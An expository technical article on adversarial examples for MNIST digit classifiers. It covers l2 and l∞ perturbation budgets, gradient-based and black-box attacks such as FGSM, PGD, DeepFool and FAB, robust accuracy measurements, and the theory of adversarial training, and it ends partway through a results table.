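# Adversarial examples on handwritten-digit classifiers: attack budgets, choice of norm and the geometry of the loss surface

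## Digit images, perturbation sizes and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial examples occur in speech recognition and malware detection as well as in images, but much of the early work used MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Ordinary classifiers make almost no mistakes on MNIST, so researchers can study fairly precisely how large a change must be before a classifier fails, and whether the shape of its loss function predicts the failure.

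MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, with grey values that most authors rescale to between 0 (background) and 1 (ink). Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges built it, by 1994, from scans collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two groups so that training and test images would resemble each other. They shrank each black-and-white scan to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes, and centred it in the larger frame. The exact procedure was later lost, until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed it by adjusting their own processing until the results matched the original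 images almost pixel for pixel. When they retrained a variant of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, it misread 0.82% of the test images.

### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives the image as a list x of 784 numbers. A neural network turns the list into ten scores, z₀ to z₉, one for each digit; these scores are the logits. A final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

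p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉))

The network labels the image with the digit it gives the highest probability. Most experiments measure how badly the network does on an image with the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true digit y. The loss is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5, and 4.6 when p_y is 0.01.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training images. An attacker who knows the network can instead hold the weights fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, which consists of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The derivative of L with respect to a logit z_k is p_k for a wrong digit and p_k − 1 for the right one, and the chain rule carries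 these values back through the layers to the pixels.

### Two measures of size

An attack is only interesting if it has a limit, since anyone can turn a 3 into a 7 by drawing a 7. The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and it means nothing until one says how to measure the change. Two measures dominate the MNIST literature. If δ is the list of 784 pixel changes, then

- the l∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|;
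- the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ₇₈₄²).

Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, switching one pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1.0 in both the l2 and l∞ norms. The two norms can differ greatly when many pixels change. An l∞ budget of 0.3, the usual setting for MNIST, lets all 784 pixels change by 0.3 at once, which gives an l2 length of √784 × 0.3 = 8.4. The average MNIST image has an l2 length of only 9.21, a figure that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use to scale their budgets in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Erasing the digit completely is therefore only a slightly larger change in l2 than the faint grey haze that the l∞ budget permits.

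| Change to the image | l∞ size | l2 size |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel flips from black to white | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels flip | 1 | 2 |
| 44 pixels move by 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.99 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.071 | 0.071 | 2 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| An average digit disappears | 1 | 9.21 |

For any change to an MNIST image, the l2 size is between 1 and 28 times the l∞ size, a range too wide for a budget in one norm to translate into a budget in the other. For example, an l2 budget of 2 and an l∞ budget of 0.3 each permit some images that the other rules out. Fully flipping four pixels is within the l2 budget but exceeds the l∞ budget. Changing every pixel by 0.3 is within the l∞ budget, but its l2 size is 8.4, more than four times the l2 budget.

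### The first reports

Two groups described the effect on MNIST in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a 2013 conference), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s. They limited the sum of the pixel changes to the equivalent of about 20 fully flipped pixels and used gradient descent to push a 3 across the decision boundary. The result looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. The researchers were mainly interested in malware in PDF files and used the digits as a visual illustration.

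Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they looked for the closest image in l2 distance that a network would assign to a chosen wrong class. The networks they tested on MNIST included two small ones with test errors of about 1.6%. Root-mean-square changes of 0.058 per pixel for one network and 0.065 for the other reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Multiplied by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, these figures give l2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a considerably larger change, caused no errors in either network. The errors must therefore depend heavily on the direction of the change, not only on its size.

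A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation, which is that small changes to many pixels add up when they all push a unit's output in the same direction. If a unit computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε × m × 784. At ε = 0.25 that is 196m. If the weights are all of equal size and the signs of the pixel changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only about 7m. With a single gradient step at an l∞ budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

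### Robust accuracy and margin

Error under one attack depends on the attack as well as the classifier, because a better attack might cause more errors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines an error that does not depend on the choice of attack. For each image x, let B(x) be the set of all images within the budget. The robust classification error is the probability, over images x and their true labels y, that the classifier gives at least one image in B(x) a label other than y. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this error. Since x belongs to B(x), an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The definition also assumes that y is the right label for every image in B(x), which is clearly true at small budgets but clearly false at an l2 budget close to 9.

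In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) express the same demand in terms of the loss. The robust loss is the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can produce, averaged over all images. Training methods for robustness are designed to lower it.

The margin of an image x is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A correctly classified image withstands every attack within a budget ε if its margin is greater than ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a margin above ε. It never increases as ε grows. For a linear classifier that decides between two digits by the sign of w·x + b, the margin, ignoring the limits on pixel values, is |w·x + b| divided by the l2 length of w for l2 distance, or by the sum of the absolute weights for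 l∞ distance. Deep networks have no such formula. A successful attack produces a misclassified image near x, and the distance to that image is an upper bound on the margin, though the true margin may be much smaller.

Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports a milder case, in which two attacks on an undefended MNIST network respected the same l∞ limit. Moving every pixel by the full ε lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points. Moving each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so that most pixels moved by less than ε, lowered it by under 6 points.

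A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no permitted change to a given image can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. It usually understates robust accuracy, because a proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained a network for provable l∞ robustness on a version of MNIST in which they had rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. Its ordinary accuracy was 97.65% and its certified accuracy 97.00%, so its robust accuracy was known to within 0.65 percentage points. On the original images, the same method certified only 62.3%.

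### Nearly black and white

Rounding matters surprisingly much, given that MNIST images are nearly black and white to begin with. The original scans had no grey, and most of the grey in MNIST comes from shrinking them. Goodfellow and colleagues called the images "essentially binary" and used this to justify their budget of 0.25. They reasoned that if a pixel encodes only "ink" or "no ink", a classifier should cope with a change of that size, as human readers easily do. Even with a budget of 0.3, a background pixel rises no higher than 0.3 and a full ink pixel falls no lower than 0.7, so a cut-off at 0.5 would restore both. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues describe l∞ robustness on MNIST as "a particularly easy case". The argument does not apply in l2, where a budget of 2 is enough to change several pixels from black to white.

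Ding and colleagues tested the effect of this property by blurring the edges of the strokes to various degrees and training new networks on each version. People can still read the blurred digits, and ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy on every version. Networks trained to resist attacks at an l∞ budget of 0.3, however, became clearly less robust as the blur grew. The difference persisted when attacks were allowed to push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is not fully explained by pixels at 0 or 1 leaving an attacker less room. Blurring also brings the classes closer together, but this does not fully explain the difference either. When the researchers shrank the contrast of the rounded images until their classes were exactly as close as those of a blurred version, robustness was still 98.6%, against 91.3% for the blurred digits. They did not find a full explanation,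 but the experiment establishes that robust accuracy depends on a dataset's pixel statistics and not just on how hard its digits are to read.

### Two surfaces, both called flat

The loss L depends on both the image and the weights, and can be drawn as a surface over either. With the weights fixed, L is a surface over the 784-dimensional space of pixel values, where each test image is a point. Varying the weights with the images fixed gives a surface over a much larger space, with one dimension for each weight and bias. That space has 109,386 dimensions for the small network that Ismalej and colleagues used, which has layers of 128, 64 and 10 units. The height at each point on the weight surface is usually an average over many images.

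Researchers call the loss surface "flat" over both images and weights, often without saying which they mean. It is flat around an image if small changes to the pixels hardly raise the loss, and flat around the trained weights if small changes to the weights hardly raise it. An attacker changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone, so flatness around an image directly affects attacks, but any connection with flatness around the weights needs an argument.

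The loss surface over images can be flat at a point whether or not a misread image lies nearby. When the network gives the true digit a probability very near 1, the factors p_k and p_k − 1 at the start of the gradient calculation are all close to zero, so the gradient usually is too. Biggio and colleagues met a similar problem in their malware tests. Neural networks seemed to resist attack much better than the other classifiers did, which they traced to flat regions where gradient descent stopped after a few steps. The attack succeeded once they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files.

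### Why the digits are still in use

Ordinary accuracy on MNIST stopped being a challenge long ago, but Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* that robustness on even this toy dataset was far from solved, because the best defence of the time still failed under tiny changes that meant nothing to a human reader. Since then, the dataset's main attraction has been its small size. Mądry and colleagues could restart their attack from 100,000 random points around a single image to check whether a few starts had missed anything. Proofs of robustness require steeply more computation as networks grow, but they are feasible for networks that classify digits well. In 2026 Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 networks to compare three kinds of attack training at five budgets, with three random starts for each combination. They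 list the restriction to small networks on MNIST as one of the study's limitations.

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks against l∞ attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the digits, accuracy under attack was around 90% and nearly the same for test images as for training images. On the photographs, the network withstood almost all attacks on its training images but managed only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, even though the usual l∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, a tenth of the limit for MNIST. Part of the gap seems to come from the pixel values. When Ding and colleagues pushed the colour values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1, making the photographs more like MNIST in this respect, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the same networks' accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

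## How an attack searches within an l2 or l∞ budget

An attack budget permits far too many changes to try them all. Even if every pixel of an MNIST image could only rise or fall by ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible changes. An attacker who knows the network can use the gradient instead. Over a short enough distance, the loss surface is close to a tilted plane, for which the best permitted change has a simple formula.

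### The best single step

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the image x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄

The attacker cannot alter L(x), so the task is to make the sum as large as the budget allows.

An l∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each pixel's change δᵢ independently. The term gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel, is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best change is therefore δ = ε × sign(g). Each pixel contributes ε|gᵢ|, so to first order the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the l1 norm of g.

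All the pixels share an l2 budget, so changing one pixel more leaves less for the rest. The dot product of g and δ equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest, at 1, when δ points the same way as g, so the best change is δ = ε × g / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the l2 norm of g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.

In both cases, the size of the gain is given by the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of l∞ is l1, and l2 is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derive the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) explains that the error of the approximation is of order ε² for a smooth loss. Halving a small budget therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

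The l∞ step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, where the loss depends on the pixels only through a single weighted sum, no other change within the l∞ budget increases the loss more than FGSM does. An FGSM step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

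### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient is g = (6, −3, 2). Its l1 norm is 11 and its l2 norm is 7. The table shows the gain that the linear approximation predicts for each of four possible changes.

| Change | δ | Predicted gain | l∞ size | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.173 |
| Normalised gradient, ε = 0.1 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.70 | 0.086 | 0.1 |
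| Gradient scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1 | (0.1, −0.05, 0.033) | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| Normalised gradient, ε = 0.173 | (0.148, −0.074, 0.049) | 1.21 | 0.148 | 0.173 |

At ε = 0.1, the sign step increases the loss more than the normalised gradient step, but only because an l∞ budget of 0.1 allows a longer step than an l2 budget of 0.1. When the normalised gradient step is scaled to the same l2 length as the sign step, it increases the loss more, but it changes the first pixel by more than the l∞ budget allows.

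The scaled gradient in the third row stays within the l∞ budget but leaves part of it unused, since the second and third pixels could have moved further without exceeding it. Ismalej and colleagues used this step as their "l∞-bounded" attack, which explains why it did so much less damage than FGSM to their undefended network.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the second pixel is already black, at 0, so the attacker cannot lower it as the gradient indicates. Under the l∞ budget, the attacker loses that pixel's contribution, and the gain drops from 1.1 to 0.8. Under the l2 budget of 0.1, removing that pixel's part of the step leaves a gain of 0.57, but the attacker can raise it to 0.63 by using the freed budget to change the other two pixels more. This happens often on MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

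### Projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the slope may change along the way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their experiments, which dealt with barely visible changes, but an l∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.3 is a much longer journey. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh at each one. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the attacker proceeds as follows:

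1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α: α × sign(g) for l∞, or α × g / ‖g‖₂ for l2.
4. If the total change δ from the original image now exceeds the budget, project it, which means moving to the nearest permitted point. For l∞, cut every δᵢ back to the range from −ε to ε. For l2, shrink the whole of δ until its length is ε.
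5. Cut any pixel value below 0 or above 1 back to the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

The fifth step cannot make the perturbation exceed the budget, because the original pixel is valid and clipping only moves the altered pixel closer to it.

With the same three pixels, an l∞ budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.04 and, for simplicity, a start at x itself, the change after two steps is (0.08, −0.08, 0.08). If the slope for the third pixel has reversed by then, making the gradient (5, −3, −2), the third step gives (0.12, −0.12, 0.04), which projection reduces to (0.1, −0.1, 0.04). The third pixel's change has fallen from 0.08 to 0.04, whereas FGSM would have pushed it to 0.1, past the point where more brightness raises the loss. The l2 projection scales the whole change by one factor. A change of (0.12, −0.09, 0) has length 0.15, so a budget of 0.1 shrinks it to (0.08,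 −0.06, 0).

Steps 3 and 4 both depend on the norm. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) treat the whole procedure as steepest ascent in the norm that defines the budget. They explain that the steps have a fixed size because a confident network has a tiny gradient at a clean image, so steps proportional to the gradient would hardly change the image. Taking the gradient's sign or dividing it by its length keeps the direction and discards the magnitude.

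If the step size α is too small, the attack never reaches the edge of the permitted region, and if it is too large, the attack jumps back and forth across good points. For attacks of 100 steps, Mądry and colleagues set α to 2.5ε/100, which allows a total movement of 2.5ε, more than the 2ε needed to cross from one edge of the region to the opposite edge. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, instead tried six step sizes for attacks of 150 steps and kept the ones that worked best on average, ε/10 for l∞ and ε/4 for l2.

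One run of PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but there may be a higher one elsewhere, so attackers usually restart from new random points and keep the best result. With their 100,000 restarts per image, Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Restarts still help a little, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the label of an image that is already close to a decision boundary. At an l∞ budget of 0.09, Croce and Hein's undefended network kept 16.5% accuracy after one start, 14.2% after ten and 12.8% after a hundred.

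### Looking for the smallest successful change

PGD tests whether it can change an image's predicted label within one fixed budget, so a researcher who wants the curve of accuracy against ε has to run it again for every point. Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. The size of the change they find is an upper bound on the image's margin, so a single run over the test set gives an accuracy figure for every budget. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard for neural networks, so these attacks also approximate.

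Most of these attacks start from the margin formula for a linear classifier. Suppose the true digit's logit is 1.4 higher than a rival digit's, and the difference between them, rival minus true, has gradient (6, −3, 2). If both logits were linear, the boundary between the two digits would be at an l2 distance of 1.4/7 = 0.2 and an l∞ distance of 1.4/11, or about 0.127. The denominators are the gradient's l2 and l1 norms, the same dual norms that appear in the single-step formula.

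DeepFool, an attack from 2016, applies this formula repeatedly. At the current point, it computes the distance to the boundary with each of the nine wrong digits, as if the network were linear, and moves to the nearest boundary. Real boundaries curve, so the label may not change at once, in which case DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point. It stops at the first misclassified image, which makes it very fast. But as Croce and Hein point out, the procedure has no step that moves the search back towards the original image, so the image it finds is often further from the original than necessary.

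Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack minimises the squared length of δ plus a constant c times the true digit's lead in logits, where a lead below zero counts as zero. A larger c puts more weight on changing the label and less on keeping δ short. A binary search looks for the smallest c that still produces a misclassified image. The result is usually much better than DeepFool's, but the attack takes far longer. Croce and Hein allowed it 40 rounds of binary search and 10,000 iterations.

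Their own fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and adds a pull towards the original image. Each iteration has four parts:

- FAB finds the nearest approximate boundary, as DeepFool does. It then computes the closest valid point on that boundary twice, once from the current image and once from the original. Both calculations respect the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips afterwards.
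- The next image is a weighted average of these two points. The original's weight grows as the current image gets further from the boundary, up to a cap of 0.1 on MNIST.
- The step then overshoots by 5%, which makes it more likely to cross the real boundary.
- If the label has changed, FAB records the image and moves a tenth of the way back to the original before continuing.

At the end, three rounds of interpolation between the original image and the closest misclassified one slightly reduce the size of the change. Later restarts begin at half the smallest distance found so far.

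On the undefended MNIST network, FAB's successful changes had an average l∞ size of 0.066, against 0.078 for DeepFool. In l2, the averages were 1.00 for FAB, 1.01 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.13 for DeepFool. On 1,000 images, FAB with ten starts took 161 seconds and Carlini and Wagner's attack took 944 seconds, while PGD with 100 starts took 3,825 seconds to cover five budgets. Croce and Hein concede that this last figure is somewhat unfair to PGD, because an image that can be attacked successfully at one budget can be at every larger one too, and so needs no further attack.

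FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because it uses differences of logits. The same scaling can make PGD on the cross-entropy loss fail, because once the true digit's probability rounds to 1, the gradient is exactly 0 and PGD has no direction to follow.

A fixed-budget attack can also use bisection to estimate the smallest change that fools the classifier. If the attack fails at 0.1 and succeeds at 0.2, the next trial is at 0.15, and ten halvings narrow the range about a thousandfold. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* to compare how far individual images were from the boundaries of different classifiers.

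### Attacks without the network's gradients

All these methods need useful gradients. Schott and colleagues listed three ways to do without the target network's own.

A transfer attack computes a change δ on a substitute network, then searches along the line x + tδ for the smallest t that makes the target network misclassify the image x. It succeeds to the extent that the same changes work on both networks. A score-based attack needs the target's output scores. In the simplest version, the attacker estimates the gradient of the loss by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the change in the loss, which takes at least 785 evaluations per gradient for an MNIST image.

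Label-only attacks, also called decision-based attacks, use only the digit the network returns. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and makes small random moves, keeping those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. Schott and colleagues describe it as competitive with gradient-based attacks in l2. They added the Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. It scatters black and white dots over the digit until the label changes, then restores the altered pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the image stays misclassified, until it can restore no more.

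These attacks need many queries and have little advantage over PGD on an ordinary network, but they are a useful check because they don't rely on the model's own gradient, which can be uninformative. Yadav and colleagues ran such a check with SPSA, which estimates gradients from output scores. For most of their classifiers, they found no sign that uninformative gradients had weakened the gradient-based attacks. The exception was a family of random-feature models with a Laplacian kernel, which nobody had designed as a defence. SPSA reduced the accuracy of these models well below the level the gradient-based attacks had reached.

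### Keeping the worst result for each image

One successful attack shows that an image is not robust, so evaluators run several attacks and mark an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each break 60 out of 100 images, with 50 images in common. Robust accuracy appears to be 40% under either attack alone, but together they break 70 images, so the true figure is at most 30%.

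No single attack makes the others redundant. At an l2 budget of 2.5, PGD from 100 starts failed on one of the 500 images that Croce and Hein tested, while DeepFool, though inaccurate at smaller budgets, succeeded on all of them. Schott and colleagues accordingly kept the best attack for each image. Yadav and colleagues report the lower of two overall accuracies, one from PGD and one from a version that adapts its step size. This rule is slightly weaker than choosing the best attack per image whenever the two attacks succeed on different images.

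### What happens to undefended networks

Croce and Hein's undefended network came from Mądry's group and classified 98.7% of clean test images correctly. The table shows its percentage accuracy under attack, measured on 1,000 test images for l∞ and 500 for l2.

| Budget | DeepFool | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ 0.03 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| l∞ 0.05 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
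| l∞ 0.07 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| l∞ 0.09 | 33.2 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| l∞ 0.11 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| l2 0.5 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| l2 1 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| l2 1.5 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| l2 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| l2 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Accuracy declines unevenly as the budget grows. Under PGD with 100 starts, it drops by 62 points between l∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.09, so well over half the images seem to have margins in that range. PGD and FAB work quite differently but agree to within about two points throughout, which suggests, but does not prove, that the figures are close to the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran Carlini and Wagner's attack only in l2, where it was never more than two points behind the best attack.

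FAB's average distances are 1.00 in l2 and 0.066 in l∞, a ratio of about 15. For a linear classifier without pixel limits, this ratio would equal the l1 norm of the gradient divided by its l2 norm. That ratio is 28 when all 784 entries have the same magnitude, and 15 when about 230 entries do and the rest are zero. Very roughly, the network's decision depends on a few hundred pixels, and an l2 attacker saves budget by leaving the others unchanged.

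As a teaching demonstration, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and PGD in *Evasion Attacks* on a small convolutional network with 98.63% clean accuracy. All their budgets are in l∞, and the figures are again percentages.

| l∞ budget | FGSM | PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 27.73 |
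| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

If the loss were linear over the permitted region, FGSM would be the best possible attack and PGD could not improve on it. This is nearly the case at a budget of 0.02. The gap between the attacks then grows with the budget, because the slope at the original image becomes a poorer guide to the loss further away. It closes again at 0.30 only because the network classifies almost no images correctly after either attack. A single long step can fail badly on other networks. Mądry and colleagues report that one undefended network kept 6.4% accuracy against FGSM at 0.3, which is higher than the accuracy of Croce and Hein's network against PGD at little more than a third of that budget.

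Hummel and colleagues' PGD attack could have been stronger. It used one random start and 20 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.2 from its starting value. That is enough for a black or white pixel to cross its permitted range at budgets up to 0.2, but a mid-grey pixel has twice the range and may not cross it at budgets above 0.1. When they repeated the attack at a budget of 0.15 with five different random starts, accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%. The average is therefore stable, but keeping the worst result for each image would have given a lower accuracy.

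A stronger attack would not, however, close the gap in accuracy between the two networks. At an l∞ budget of 0.05, one start of PGD reduced the accuracy of Croce and Hein's network to 76.0%, but that of Hummel and colleagues' network only to 93.90%. The second network's accuracy at a given budget is close to the first's at half that budget. The second has 75% accuracy at 0.10, and the first has 75% at 0.05. At 0.20 the second has 6%, and interpolation gives about 8% for the first at 0.10. The second network's margins must therefore be about twice as large, although the clean accuracies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

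Network size is an unlikely reason. Mądry and colleagues' network is larger, with a hidden layer of 1,024 units instead of 128, and they found that among networks trained on clean images, larger ones resisted single-step attacks better. Training time is a more plausible reason. Hummel and colleagues stopped after only two passes through the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness, because the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients. By the margin formula, larger gradients mean shorter distances to the boundary unless the lead in logits grows just as fast. Neither Mądry's group nor Hummel's varied the length of training for its own network, so this explanation of the difference between them remains a conjecture.

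## Adversarial training at an l∞ budget of 0.3 and what the network learns

A network trained only on clean digits can lose all its accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.3. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network to classify attacked versions of the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM in 2014, but iterative attacks still broke the resulting networks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead and obtained a network that kept about 89% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

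### The objective and the training loop

Their training method follows from a single objective. If θ stands for the network's weights, the goal is to find

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is over all changes δ that move no pixel by more than 0.3, and E is the average over images x and their true labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Objectives of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1940s.

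If the highest loss within the budget around an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network assigns the true digit more than half the probability at every permitted point, so no attack within the budget can change the label. But PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss during training is evidence of robustness, not proof.

For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

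1. Move every pixel by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.01, keeping each image within the budget and the valid pixel range.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked images with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

The 40 steps can move each pixel by a total of 0.4, enough to cross the 0.3-wide range open to a black or white pixel. The trainer attacks each image from one starting point, because the image will get a new random start the next time it comes up. Every weight update takes 41 gradient computations instead of one.

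### Is the gradient at the attacked image the right one?

The third step treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst change δ* depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, justifies this. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and only one δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the gradient of the loss at x + δ*. A small change in the weights moves δ*, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because δ* already maximises it.

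Neural networks violate these conditions. Their loss has kinks because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land on a kink. PGD also finds local rather than global maxima. They answered that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller region, so the update at least reduces the loss at that adversarial example. Maini and colleagues concede that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, and rely on the method's practical success.

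Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false because the maximiser may not be unique. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample in his slides (*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*). In it, the loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so its maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent moves θ below 0, which raises |θ|.

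In that example θ was already at its best value, but a tie can also lead to a training step that raises the robust loss when improvement is possible. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and two perturbations produce losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0 they tie. If the attack returns the first perturbation, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second, and with it the robust loss, rises from 1 to 1.3. Lowering a alone would have reduced both losses. A smaller step would still raise the robust loss, because the second loss rises by three times the step size.

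Under the correct reading of the theorem, a training step must lower the loss at every perturbation that ties for the highest loss. Latorre and colleagues based a training method on this. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, but PGD training did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. They say current theory cannot explain why.

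Theoretical guarantees exist only for simpler cases. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that a modified PGD attack converges on two-layer networks, and bound the total training time if the data are linearly separable. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe a simple setting with a linear classifier in which alternating best responses by attacker and trainer may never converge, even though a stable and provably robust solution exists. The case for adversarial training on MNIST is therefore mainly empirical. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and the trained network withstood attacks.

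### Accuracy at the training budget

The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, this architecture reached 99.2% accuracy on clean test images and 0.0% under PGD at a budget of 0.3. For the adversarially trained network, Mądry and colleagues measured the following accuracies, all at the same budget.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy (%) |
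|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
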